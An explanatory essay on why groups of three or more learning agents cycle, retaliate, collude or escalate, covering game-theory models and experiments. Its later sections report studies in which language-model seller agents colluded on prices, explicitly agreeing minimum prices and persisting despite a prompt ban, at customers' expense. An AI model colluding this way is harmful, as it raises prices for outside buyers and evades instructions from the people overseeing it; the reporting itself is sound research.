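Biologists know this limit as the secant condition, from studying feedback loops within cells. Arcak and Sontag (2007), in *A Passivity-Based Stability Criterion for a Class of Interconnected Systems*, give the general form for agents that differ. Each agent has a ratio of response strength to damping, and the equilibrium is stable if the product of these ratios is below sec(π/*N*)^*N*, which is 8 for three agents. When all the agents have the same damping, the equilibrium is unstable above the limit.

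Agents can remain stable above this limit if their damping differs. If one of the three forgets ten times as fast as the other two, the limit on the product rises from 8 to 24.2, according to a standard stability test. Differences between agents also help in the dining philosophers problem.

*On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* (Gao and Pavel, 2018) analyses a learning rule that lets us work out how sharply agents would have to respond to cross the limit. Each agent gives every action a score, which drifts towards the action's current payoff. It then chooses an action with probability proportional to *e*^(score/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the agent's choices less random, until it chooses the highest-scoring action nearly every time. In Jordan's game, this rule gives *b*/*a* = 1/*T*, so three agents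 fail to settle if *T* is below ½. The last column of the table shows how often an agent at the limit would choose the better action after its neighbour had repeated one choice for a very long time.

| Agents in the ring | Stable up to *b*/*a* of | How often an agent at the limit takes the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no limit | – |
| 3 | 2 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.41 | 94% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 92% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 89% |

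Three agents therefore need very little randomness to settle, though ten need more. The spiral turns inwards if each of the three takes the worse action a little more than 2% of the time even when the better one is obvious. Gao and Pavel prove that the same rule converges in all two-player zero-sum games.

Even when an equilibrium is stable, agents may not reach it from every starting point. Arcak and Sontag describe a three-part ring with a product of 7.5, just inside the limit. Small disturbances die away, but a simulation started further from the equilibrium cycles forever. This can't happen if the limit holds everywhere, not only at the equilibrium. Agents that follow the temperature rule in Jordan's game meet this stricter condition because they respond most sharply at the equilibrium.

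The two-agent guarantee assumes that agents adjust smoothly. Two agents with *b* = 3*a* that update in separate steps settle only if each update erases less than a fifth of the old score. With larger steps, they overshoot and spiral outwards. *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) reports similar instability in a broader family of learning rules. In games like matching pennies, two players that adapt fast enough to each other's moves cycle or even behave chaotically.

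### Which cycles last

Fictitious play and the replicator dynamic both lead to the six-step cycle in Jordan's game. Biggar and Papadimitriou show when to expect such a cycle in other games. They draw an arrow from one combination of choices to another whenever a single player can make the change without doing worse, and then ask which loops of arrows are stable. A loop is stable in their sense if players who start anywhere in some region keep following it and end up in the same long-run pattern.

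The test follows the running totals through one lap. The totals change at a constant rate during each run, so a matrix describes the run's effect. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect of a whole lap. The loop is stable if the combined matrix has a single largest eigenvalue, that eigenvalue is greater than 1, and players whose totals match its eigenvector spend some time at every combination in the right order. The runs grow by a factor equal to this eigenvalue from one lap to the next. For Jordan's game it is about 17.9, or roughly 1.62 to the sixth power. For matching pennies the relevant factor is 1. The players keep following the four-step cycle, but nothing pulls them towards any one of the infinitely many orbits around the equilibrium.

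Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a loop is stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when it is stable under best-response dynamics, a version of fictitious play that follows the same path as the original at a different speed. This suggests that the cycling doesn't happen only because agents always pick the action with the highest total.

They also prove that any loop longer than four steps is stable if no arrow leads out of it. This depends only on which changes the players prefer, not on the exact payoffs. At each step of Jordan's cycle, exactly one player wants to change, so no arrow leads out of it. The same is true in any ring of three or more agents with two choices each and an odd number of reversed links. When the one dissatisfied agent changes its choice, the agent watching it becomes dissatisfied, and so on round the ring. The three routers form such a ring. If they used either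 of these learning rules to divide their traffic, they could be drawn into the cycle even though a stable division exists.

Two agents can also have such a loop if they have more options. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley gave the first example of fictitious play failing to converge, with two players and three actions each. His game resembles rock-paper-scissors, except that a tie is worse for both players than a loss. Suppose one plays rock and the other paper. The first switches to scissors, the second to rock, the first to paper, and so on through all six combinations that aren't ties. Play never leaves this loop, and the time spent at each combination grows by a constant factor with every lap. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the averages converge by Robinson's theorem because the game is zero-sum.

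Adding a third agent or a third action can therefore produce a lasting cycle. Berger's result shows that two agents using fictitious play will not get stuck in such a cycle if at least one of them has only two actions.

### Three players who don't spiral outwards

Some groups of three agents behave like a pair. *Nash Equilibrium and Learning Dynamics in Three-Player Matching m-Action Games* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2024) describes a game in which three companies each choose a market. Buyers prefer X's product to Y's, Y's to Z's and Z's to X's. When two companies compete in the same market, the one buyers prefer wins and the other loses. A company alone in its market gets an intermediate payoff, and a separate payoff applies when all three choose the same market.

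With two markets, the outcome depends on *s*, how much more a company earns when all three meet than when it is alone. In the simulations, a company earned 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 when alone.

| Payoff when all three meet | *s* | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | positive | all settle in the same market |
| 0 | zero | orbit at a steady distance |
| −0.1 | negative | spiral outwards to a six-step cycle |

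The linear approximation explains all three results. Let *w* be the gap between winning and losing. Near the equilibrium, where all three companies choose at random, the replicator dynamic gives

d*x*/d*t* = ¼[(*s* + *w*)*y* + (*s* − *w*)*z*],

where *x*, *y* and *z* are the companies' deviations. Oscillations grow at a rate of −*s*/4, while a tendency for all three to lean the same way grows at *s*/2. If *s* is positive, the oscillation dies out and the companies drift into one market together. If *s* is negative, they avoid a three-way meeting and the oscillation takes over.

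When *s* is zero, X is drawn towards Y exactly as strongly as Y is driven away from X. Each pair plays a kind of matching pennies, so the three companies play three such games at once and orbit steadily, as two players do. But in Jordan's game, no player responds directly to the player that responds to it. As *s* falls towards −*w*, an extreme that Fujimoto and colleagues' assumptions just exclude, X responds less and less to Y and simply avoids Z. The game then approaches a ring with three reversed links, which is Jordan's game with some of the labels swapped. Three players spiral outwards in these games because their reactions run one way, not only because there are three of them.

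With more than two markets, the outcome also depends on whether competition between two companies raises or lowers the total payoff. If it raises the total, the companies gradually abandon all but two markets and then behave as before. If it lowers the total, they spread out. If the companies would gain when they all meet but lose when they meet in pairs, whether they end up together depends on where they start.

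### More players and more complicated games

These small games are easy to analyse because they are so structured. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, instead chose the payoffs at random. Their players follow a learning rule with one setting for how fast they forget and another for how sharply they respond to differences in past payoffs. The paper examines how large the ratio of forgetting to responsiveness must be for play to converge to a single equilibrium.

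When the players' payoffs are unrelated to one another and each has a very large number of actions, the ratio must exceed √(*e*(*p* − 1)) for *p* players, which is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three and 4.95 for ten. In zero-sum games, two players settle with any forgetting at all, while three or more behave chaotically unless they forget fast enough. This matches the secant condition, although the games are very different.

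Sanders and colleagues conclude that failure to settle may be normal in complicated competitive games with many players. They found chaos mainly when players' payoffs were negatively related. When players tend to want the same outcomes, the usual alternative to a single equilibrium is several stable ones, so the group settles, but nobody can predict on which one. It is unclear how well results from random games apply to real ones, in which payoffs usually follow some pattern. The theory assumes a huge number of actions, but the five-player simulations gave each player only four, because the number of payoffs to store grows so fast. Those simulations matched the theory less closely than the two-player ones.

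Learning can also fail to converge with only two players. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) had earlier found both cycles and chaos in two-player games with random payoffs. Adding a third player widens the range of conditions under which learning fails to converge.

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell prove a more general result about a large class of learning rules. They call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs, and they show that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to lead to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one. Fictitious play and the replicator dynamic are both uncoupled, since a player needs to know only its own payoffs and what the others do.

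This theorem means only that every such rule fails in some game, not that it fails in most games or in any particular one. It also does not cover what agents could achieve by telling one another what they want or by inferring it. The gym assistants, for example, could avoid the problem by comparing their owners' preferences and agreeing on a rota.

Looking ahead may also help. Suppose each player in Jordan's game responds to where its neighbour will be *k* units of time from now, judging by the neighbour's current movement. With *N* players, the oscillation near equilibrium then shrinks if *k* is greater than cos(π/*N*). For two players, any foresight is enough. Three players must look more than half a unit ahead, which is about 7% of a full cycle at their original speed. Fujimoto and colleagues leave the three-player case to future work, but note that such rules converge in two-player zero-sum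 games.

### When cycling pays better than settling

In Jordan's game, the players do better as a group by cycling than by reaching the equilibrium, so agents should not necessarily want to settle. Two of the three players get what they want at every step of the cycle, compared with an average of one and a half at the equilibrium, where all three toss coins.

Three players can earn much more by cycling than at equilibrium. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, by Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, studies a ring in which each of three players wants to differ from the one before. A player gets nothing for matching, 1 for playing heads against tails, and *M* for playing tails against heads. At the only equilibrium, the three together earn 3*M*/(*M* + 1), which is always less than 3. When they cycle through six combinations of actions, they together earn *M* + 1. If *M* is 9, that is 10 instead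 of 2.7. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that under the replicator dynamic, the players approach this cycle from almost every starting point where each player gives both actions some probability.

A high total payoff can still be shared unfairly. At each step, one player gets *M*, another gets 1 and the third gets nothing. Each step lasts longer than the last, so whoever is getting nothing waits longer each time. The calculation also leaves out any penalty for switching, which would matter less as the steps lengthened but could be large at the start.

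The agents' gains may come at other people's expense. Ligett and Piliouras's *Beating the Best Nash without Regret* describes a standard model of competition in which sellers make no profit at any equilibrium. Sellers that learn from experience can still make substantial profits in this model, even when there are only two of them, and their customers pay for those profits.

### Do language-model agents learn like this?

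The models describe agents that respond to accumulated payoffs in a consistent way. Sanders and colleagues say their type of learning rule matches how people learn simple games reasonably well, though Pangallo and colleagues think people probably change how they learn as they go. Language-model agents could differ from both the modeled agents and people.

A trained language model's weights don't change as it plays, so it can learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, and it may not use that record as fictitious play requires. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari gave their Gemini philosophers a memory of the last three or five steps, the deadlock rate hardly changed. Those records were very short, but the result suggests that giving a model its history isn't enough to make it adapt. An agent that sees only the last 100 rounds also can't keep accumulating evidence, so its runs couldn't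 keep getting longer as they do in Jordan's game, although it could still cycle.

The models may describe training better. When several agents train together by trial and error, each becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward than usual, which resembles the replicator dynamic. An outward spiral would then appear as behaviour that keeps changing from one stage of training to the next.

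Language models can also do things that these models of learning leave out. They can read one another's instructions, explain what they want and propose a rota, so their behaviour need not be uncoupled. They might also recognise matching pennies and toss a coin from the start.

A direct test would have copies of one model play matching pennies in pairs and Jordan's game in threes, with the same payoffs, the same full record of past rounds and no messages. Fictitious play predicts about 20 runs for the pair in roughly 400 rounds, but only about 10 for the trio. Pangallo and colleagues suggest a simpler sign, which is whether players repeat their recent choices. Players caught in a cycle tend to do so, while players at a mixed equilibrium choose afresh each time. If the trios showed long and lengthening runs while the pairs' averages settled, that would be good evidence that the third agent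 matters in the way the theory predicts. If both groups simply alternated between heads and tails, or always chose heads, these learning models would not explain their behavior.

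## Retaliation and cooperation among more than two agents

The players in Jordan's game gradually shift towards whatever has worked so far. Agents that expect to meet again can instead use their choices to reward and punish one another.

In one example of a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose either to take $1 or to give the other $3. If both give, each gets $3. If both take, each gets $1. If only one takes, that player gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Giving counts as cooperation and taking as defection. *Gossip Agents* (2026), a study of reputation among agents, states the general condition: exploiting a cooperator yields the most, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and being exploited. In a single round, a player therefore always does better by defecting, whatever the other player does.

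When the same players meet repeatedly, each can base its choice on what the other did before. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this kind, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat program won a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Le Gléau, Marjou and colleagues write in *Towards Circular and Asymmetric Cooperation in a Multi-player Graph-based Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Axelrod thought a good player should be nice, provokable, forgiving and easy to understand. Tit-for-tat has all four qualities, but it can't distinguish accidental defection from deliberate defection.

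### One slip, three outcomes

Suppose a group has been cooperating and A defects once by mistake, perhaps because a payment failed. In the pair, A and B copy each other's previous move. In the ring, A copies B, B copies C and C copies A. In the trio, each agent defects if either of the others defected in the previous round. The table shows who defects in each round, worked out from these rules rather than observed in an experiment.

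| Round | Pair | Ring of three | Trio that reacts to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, by mistake | A, by mistake | A, by mistake |
| 2 | B | C | B and C |
| 3 | A | B | A, B and C |
| 4 | B | A | A, B and C |
| 5 | A | C | A, B and C |
| 6 | B | B | A, B and C |
| Long-run share of moves that are defections | 1/2 | 1/3 | all |

The pair takes turns retaliating forever, and each agent averages $2 a round instead of $3. In the ring, the defection keeps circulating. If each agent's gift goes to the agent that copies it, each averages $2.33, so adding a third agent has reduced the loss per agent. In the trio, cooperation has stopped two rounds after the slip, and each agent gets $1 a round from then on.

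Random timing would soon end the circling, as it does in any ring with no reversed links. If one randomly chosen agent moved at a time, the pair would end in mutual defection half the time, and the ring would do so a third of the time.

The ring keeps its advantage only while slips are very rare. If agents occasionally defect when they meant to cooperate, or cooperate when they meant to defect, new slips sometimes cancel old ones and sometimes add to them, and both the pair and the ring end up defecting half the time. The trio almost never recovers. If one of its agents cooperates by accident, nothing changes, because the other two are still defecting and that agent immediately resumes retaliating.

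### Punishment without a target

In round 2, B and C both mean to punish A. But each has only one move, which affects everyone, so they also punish each other. In round 3, B and C retaliate against each other, although neither had any reason to want this conflict. A had already gone back to cooperating, but it has now been punished too, so it also retaliates.

In many group games, each agent chooses one action that affects everyone in its group. *Gossip Agents* extends the prisoner's dilemma by having each agent play the same action against every other agent in its neighbourhood, with the average result as its payoff. Public goods games are similar. In the version used in *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of cooperation among language-model agents, three players each start with one point and either keep it or put it in a pot. The pot grows by half and is split equally, so each contribution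 gives every player 0.5 points. If all contribute, each ends with 1.5 points, compared with 1 if nobody does.

Now suppose A keeps its point, and B withholds its own in the next round to punish A. A and C each lose 0.5 as a result, even though C has contributed every time, while B gains 0.5 in that round. C therefore can't tell from B's move whether B is punishing A or just keeping the point for its own gain.

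This may partly explain why groups of people usually start these games generously and then contribute less and less, a pattern that *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes in its review of earlier experiments. But simple selfishness could produce the same decline.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses three language-model players in its public goods game because it treats three as the smallest group in which effects beyond those between pairs can arise. It lists conditional cooperation as one of these effects, but two players are enough for that, as tit-for-tat shows. A third player instead adds a bystander, who can be hurt when one player punishes another. The experiment uses only groups of three, so it can't show how much difference the bystander makes.

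### Aim, forgiveness and knowing the reason

If agents can treat each partner separately, cooperation among the three no longer collapses. Suppose each agent plays tit-for-tat in a separate game with each of the others, and A defects against B by mistake. A and B then take turns defecting, as before, but C's games with both remain cooperative, so only one of the six moves in each round is a defection. If A mistakenly defects against both B and C, two of the six moves are defections. B and C still cooperate with each other, because neither has defected against the other.

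Retaliating against one member is harder when the group shares a single pot. One solution is to let players give up some of their own payoff to reduce that of a member they choose, which *Corrupted by Reasoning* lists among the ways to sustain cooperation. B can then punish A and keep contributing, so C has no reason to react. Because punishing, unlike withholding, lowers the punisher's own payoff, each player would rather leave it to somebody else.

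Aimed punishment contains the feud between A and B but doesn't end it. Forgiveness can do that. Suppose each agent ignores a provocation with probability *g* and cooperates anyway. In the pair and the ring, only one agent has a grievance at any time, so the slip leads to an average of (1 − *g*)/*g* further defections before it dies out. In the trio, one defection provokes two agents, and if two or three agents defect, all three have a grievance. Let *F*₁ be the expected number of further defections after one agent has defected, and *F*₂ the number after two or three have. With *h* = 1 − *g*,

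*F*₁ = 2*h* + 2*ghF*₁ + *h*²*F*₂ and *F*₂ = 3*h* + 3*g*²*hF*₁ + (3*gh*² + *h*³)*F*₂.

Solving these gives the last column of the table.

| Chance of forgiving | Further defections in the pair or ring | Further defections in the trio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | about 2,050 |
| 33% | 2 | 27 |
| 50% | 1 | 5.6 |

Occasional forgiveness is enough to maintain cooperation between two retaliating agents, but it does little for three agents when each one's retaliation punishes everyone at once. Three such agents have to forgive much more often to do as well as two, which makes them easier to exploit.

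Each of the three agents could instead retaliate only when both of the others have defected. A single accidental defection then triggers no retaliation, but an agent that deliberately defects every round also goes unpunished. With the dollar payoffs averaged over partners, that agent gets $4 a round while the other two get $1.50 each.

Better information can help even if the agents can't direct punishment at a particular agent. Suppose everyone knows that A defected first and that B and C were responding to it. B and C defect once, A accepts this as deserved, and B and C don't retaliate against each other. All three are cooperating again by round 3, after three defections in total. This requires the agents to know why each one defected and to agree on who started it. Knowing only who defected isn't enough, because B's defection also harmed C, which would give C a reason to retaliate. Agents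 that can communicate could settle this with a short message, but an agent that disguises its actions as another's can get an innocent agent punished.

### Help passed round a ring

In the ring of three, A helps C but gets its reward from B. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson modelled such rings in *The Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (1989) to test whether they could explain cooperation in large human groups. They concluded that these rings are likely to matter only in small, close-knit groups, because the return is so indirect that the ring breaks easily.

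A simplified calculation shows how a longer ring weakens the incentive to cooperate. In each round, every agent in a ring of *n* can keep $1 or give the next agent $3, and it gives only if it received help in the previous round. An agent that stops giving saves $1 a round. The next agent stops one round later, and so on around the ring until the defector's own helper stops, *n* − 1 rounds after the defector did. From then on, the defector loses $3 a round. If *w* is the probability that there will be another round, stopping doesn't pay if 3*w*^(*n* − 1) is greater than 1.

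| Agents in the ring | Chance of another round must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 89% |

Adding the third agent again brings the largest increase. These thresholds also assume that every other agent in the ring returns help, since one agent that never helps eventually stops the whole ring. If only half of a large population returns help and rings form at random, an agent in a pair has a 50% chance of a partner that returns help. The chance that all the other agents return help is 25% in a ring of three and 0.2% in a ring of ten.

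Punishment could come sooner if each agent watched how the agent it helps treats others. If A fails to help C, B can stop helping A in the next round, however long the ring is. But as in the trio, the agent that helps B sees only that B has withheld help, not why, and so it punishes B.

Le Gléau and colleagues' graph-based prisoner's dilemma extends the ring to any network. An arrow from one player to another means that the first can help the second, and a number on the arrow sets the maximum amount of help. Players choose how much to help, from 0 to 1, instead of either cooperating or defecting. Ordinary tit-for-tat doesn't work on a one-way arrow, because the helper stops helping when the other player, who can't help back, doesn't return the favour.

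In the simulations, each player can help the next two players around the table. With three players, everyone can help everyone else, and pairwise tit-for-tat works reasonably well. With four, players sitting opposite each other can still exchange help, but the group does less well than it could. With six, no two players can help each other directly, and ordinary tit-for-tat fails completely. The number of players matters here only because it determines whether any two players can help each other.

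Le Gléau and colleagues designed a version of tit-for-tat for such networks. Each player tracks how much every other player gives to anyone, and becomes less willing to help those that give little. It then looks for the largest flow of help that leaves it and eventually returns, and helps along that route. The method worked best when it favoured longer loops, since these include more players. It works less well when several loops are equally good, as with three or five players, because the players may choose different ones. Every player must also be able to see all the help given in the previous round, which is hard to arrange when the agents belong to different companies.

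They also prove that a generous form of tit-for-tat can start cooperation in a one-way ring of any length. Each player moves part of the way from its own last level of help to a target, and the target is somewhat more generous than what it just received. If *α* is the weight on its own last level and *r* is its generosity, and everyone starts at the level *c*₀, the level after *t* rounds is

*c*ₜ = 1 − *Q*^*t*(1 − *c*₀), where *Q* = *α* + (1 − *α*)(1 − *r*).

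With *α* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.7, *Q* is 0.72, so a ring that starts with no help reaches about 90% of full cooperation in seven rounds. The number of players doesn't appear in the formula. But the proof requires all players to start at the same level and follow the same rule, so it doesn't cover a ring that includes a cheat. For that case, the paper makes a player's generosity fall whenever it gives more than it gets. The paper shows that if generosity falls fast enough, a player facing someone who never helps will eventually stop helping too.

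### Sellers that keep prices high

Markets are the best-studied case of cooperation in larger groups, since sellers that compete on price face much the same dilemma. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a simulated market in which four sellers each earn 0.20 a round if they all charge the price that maximises their joint profit. If one cuts its price while the rest hold theirs, it earns 0.34 and the others fall to 0.08, about what each earns when all four compete. A seller cannot use a price cut to punish only one rival, because the cut takes customers from all of them.

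Here, however, the threat of punishing everyone can sustain cooperation. Suppose *n* sellers of identical goods share the maximum profit equally, and all of them will cut prices to cost forever if anyone undercuts. An undercutter earns the whole profit for one round and nothing afterwards. Colluding is at least as profitable as undercutting if the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 50% for two sellers, 67% for three and 88% for eight. Collusion is therefore harder with more sellers, but patient sellers can still sustain it. Unlike the trio's slip, a price cut is normally deliberate, and in many of these experiments everyone can see who made it.

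Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game. Each agent had the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

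The explicit agreements are strong evidence of collusion. The price matching is weaker evidence, because sellers with the same costs would also end up with matching prices if they competed fiercely. How far the prices were above cost would distinguish the two, but Anthropic doesn't report that figure. It also doesn't break down the results by number of sellers or include a market with only two, so the results show that groups of three or more can collude, but not whether collusion gets harder as groups grow.

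Experiments suggest that people cooperate less in larger groups. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, had groups of two to five people play firms that choose how much to produce, where producing less keeps the price up. Pairs colluded to some extent, groups of three tended to produce at the level of the Nash equilibrium, and groups of four or five never colluded. Some of those larger groups came close to perfect competition. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews other studies with similar results, though the gap between two and three firms is sometimes small. One study found more collusion in pairs than in threes when the players couldn't communicate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant among the participants who were managers.

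In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three colleagues studied pairs of simple programs that learned to set prices by trial and error. The programs learned to retaliate against a price cut and then resume cooperating by returning to the high price. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, note that the result held when Calvano's team changed the number of firms.

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of language-model sellers. All the sellers were copies of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, instructed to value future profits. They couldn't exchange messages, but they could see one another's past prices. Each group size had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

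| Sellers | Average rounds until collusion | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | 36% |
| 4 | 542 | 11% |
| 5 | never | 3% |

Adding a third seller hardly delayed collusion, and prices rose further than with two. The higher price doesn't necessarily mean closer cooperation, because adding sellers usually lowers the competitive price and raises the price that would maximise joint profit, which leaves more room to raise prices. In Lee's market, the competitive price falls from about 1.47 with two sellers to 1.33 with four, and the price that maximises joint profit rises from about 1.93 to 2.05. In Keppo and colleagues' results, collusion clearly weakens only when a fourth seller is added, whereas among people it weakens with the third. With five sellers, the agents' written reasoning was mostly about not being undercut.

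Even with two sellers, cooperation depends heavily on being able to see what the other does. When Keppo and colleagues hid one seller's past prices from the other, prices rose by 7% instead of 22%. The seller without the information couldn't tell whether its rival was cooperating, and settled on a price it never raised. The rival tried a higher price, got no response and began to undercut.

Lee's results show that four sellers aren't always too many for collusion. Lee tested the cheapest model from each of four companies in 20 runs of 200 rounds, with the same model running all four sellers and no communication between them. The Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, the Gemini sellers 72% and the DeepSeek sellers 24%. The GPT sellers captured none, because they raised prices so far that they drove customers away. Since results varied this much between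 models with the same number of sellers, a comparison of group sizes that uses only one model, as Keppo and colleagues' main one does, may be a poor guide to other models.

When Lee mixed the models, the market with one seller from each company was less collusive than the average single-model market, but mixing in general made no significant difference. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in any market. The Gemini sellers tended to start with the highest prices and led the others to raise theirs, but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers in the same market, which priced a few cents lower. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts, which kept prices high but mostly benefited the sellers that undercut it.

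Copies of one model often make the same choices, which may help them find a common price but doesn't guarantee cooperation. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, they all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which wrecked their total score. Anthropic gives neither the number of agents nor the cause, so the result can't be attributed to group size. But it does show that identical agents can all defect without first going through the rounds of retaliation in the table.

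### When outsiders pay

The sellers' customers would prefer the trio that can't stop retaliating, because a price war means low prices. In Lee's four-seller market, moving from competition to perfect collusion raises the price from 1.33 to 2.05 and the share of demand that goes to none of the sellers from about 2% to 24%. Hammond and colleagues' category of collusion covers this kind of cooperation. Remedies that protect a group of agents from its own mistakes, such as forgiveness and clear records of who did what, can also make a cartel more stable.

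Lee points out that antitrust law generally requires an agreement. Sellers that only watch one another's prices may never make one. Telling them not to collude may not be enough either. Lee cites a 2026 study of pairs of language-model firms in which a ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Enforcers would also have to decide whom to hold responsible. If they went after the seller that raised its price first, that seller would often have gained less than the ones that followed it.

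## Escalation as a feedback loop between two parties and among three

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the harshest possible reply. Countries building up their armies and agents that can always launch another attack have no such limit, so each reply can be stronger than the last. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, devised the best-known model of this process. Richardson, a Quaker, began describing the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War (Smith, 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*).

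### Reaction, fatigue and grievance

Let *x* be A's hostility and *y* be B's. Between countries, the usual measure is military spending. If the two parties are alike, Richardson's equations are

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g* and d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*.

The left-hand sides are the rates at which A's and B's hostility change over time, *t*. Three influences determine them:

- *k* is the reaction, or how fast a party's hostility rises for each unit of its rival's.
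- *a* is the fatigue, or how fast hostility falls for each unit the party already has, for example because weapons are expensive.
- *g* is the grievance, a constant push that doesn't depend on anyone's current hostility. A negative *g* represents goodwill.

With *n* identical parties, each reacts to all the others, so *ky* becomes *k* times the sum of the others' hostility. If all of them are at the same level *x*, each faces (*n* − 1)*x* in total, and

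d*x*/d*t* = [(*n* − 1)*k* − *a*]*x* + *g*.

Hostility is stable only when (*n* − 1)*k* is less than *a*. The bracket is then negative, and hostility settles at *g*/(*a* − (*n* − 1)*k*). When (*n* − 1)*k* is greater than *a*, hostility grows faster the higher it gets. Unequal starting levels don't change this, because the parties soon move together. Subtracting one party's equation from another's shows that the gap between them shrinks at the rate *a* + *k*.

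If *a* = 1, *k* = 0.6 and *g* = 1, two parties have a total reaction of 0.6, which is below 1, and settle at 1/0.4 = 2.5 each. Three parties have a total reaction of 1.2, which is above 1, and never settle. The values of *a*, *k* and *g* are illustrative, like those in the other worked examples below, and don't come from Richardson.

| Time | Two parties: hostility of each | Three parties: hostility of each |
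|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 268 |

A party with no rivals would settle at 1 because of its grievance. In the pair, B adds 0.6 in reaction to A's 1, A adds 0.36 in reaction to that, and so on. The additions shrink, and the total is 2.5. In the trio, each party reacts to two rivals, so each round of additions is 1.2 times the one before, even though any two of the parties would be stable without the third.

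Richardson derived this result himself in *Arms and Insecurity*, a book that appeared in 1960, after his death. For three identical nations, he found that an arms race starts if the reaction to each rival is more than half the fatigue. Rapoport, in the encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, also describes his finding that three nations can be unstable together although each pair is stable. (This is the same Anatol Rapoport who wrote the tit-for-tat program.)

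Three identical parties are stable only when fatigue is more than twice the reaction to each rival. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) says they are stable whenever fatigue exceeds that reaction, but that is the condition for two parties. In the paper's example of a stable trio, fatigue is exactly twice the reaction, so any positive grievance makes hostility rise forever at a steady rate.

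Adding a third party can also make escalation much worse without causing a runaway. With *k* = 0.45, two parties settle at 1.8 each, and three settle at 10 each.

Grievance doesn't affect whether the group is stable, but in an unstable group it helps determine whether hostility rises or falls. Suppose the three parties have goodwill instead, with *g* = −1. Hostility then changes at a rate of 0.2*x* − 1, so it grows without limit if it starts above 5 and falls if it starts below. Richardson treated negative hostility as cooperation, such as trade. According to Rapoport, Richardson thought Europe before 1914 was close to such a tipping point, and that slightly fewer arms or slightly more trade might have led to a united Europe instead of a war.

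### When a third party makes no difference, or helps

The trio runs away because each party's reactions to its two rivals add up. In a response ring, each party reacts to only one other, so its total reaction is still 0.6, and all three settle at 2.5, just as two do. The same is true of a ring of any size, provided it has no reversed link. (With one, as in Jordan's game, the size of the ring does matter.)

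The number of parties also makes no difference if each party divides a fixed total reaction among its rivals. With three parties, each party's reaction to each rival drops from 0.6 to 0.3, and they settle at 2.5 again. The result is the same if each party reacts only to its most hostile rival.

If all parties have the same fatigue, the group settles when every party's total reaction to the others is below that fatigue, and escalates without limit when every total is above it. When some totals are above and others below, the outcome depends on who reacts to whom.

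Real parties can do any of these things. Smith's example of a reaction that adds up across rivals is Britain's policy before the First World War of having a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. An agent with a fixed budget for computing power may have to divide its reaction, because the computing power it uses to counter one rival is not available to counter another.

A third party can also calm the other two. Richardson assumed that every reaction was hostile, but Beckmann and colleagues consider an "attenuator", such as a peacekeeping force, which gets more involved as the others become more hostile and reduces the hostility of both. Suppose A and B react to each other with *k* = 1.2, so their hostility would grow without limit if C were absent. C's involvement rises by 0.5 for each unit of hostility from either of them and fades at a rate of 1. Each unit of involvement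 reduces the hostility of both A and B at a rate of 0.5. With C involved, their hostility oscillates before settling at 3.3 each.

In Beckmann and colleagues' own example, A and B react to each other twice as strongly as their fatigue restrains them. This kind of mediator prevents a runaway, but hostility rises and falls forever because the mediator's involvement takes time to build up and fade. A stronger mediator would make the swings faster but wouldn't end them. If A and B reacted even more strongly, the swings would grow.

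### Large groups with mixed reactions

The ecologist Robert May asked a similar question about ecosystems in his 1972 paper *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* He considered *n* species, each of which would return to its normal level at a rate of 1 if the others stayed constant. Any species affects any other with probability *C*, and the strength of the effect is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. May found that a large system is almost certainly stable if *σ*√(*nC*) is less than 1, and almost certainly unstable if it is greater.

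Hostile reactions all push in the same direction, so their total grows in proportion to the number of rivals, while random effects partly cancel out and their total grows only with the square root. If every party affects every other with a typical strength of 0.1, May's limit is about 100 parties, compared with 10 in Richardson's model. Fewer links also help, since halving *C* in May's formula doubles the number of parties that can be stable together.

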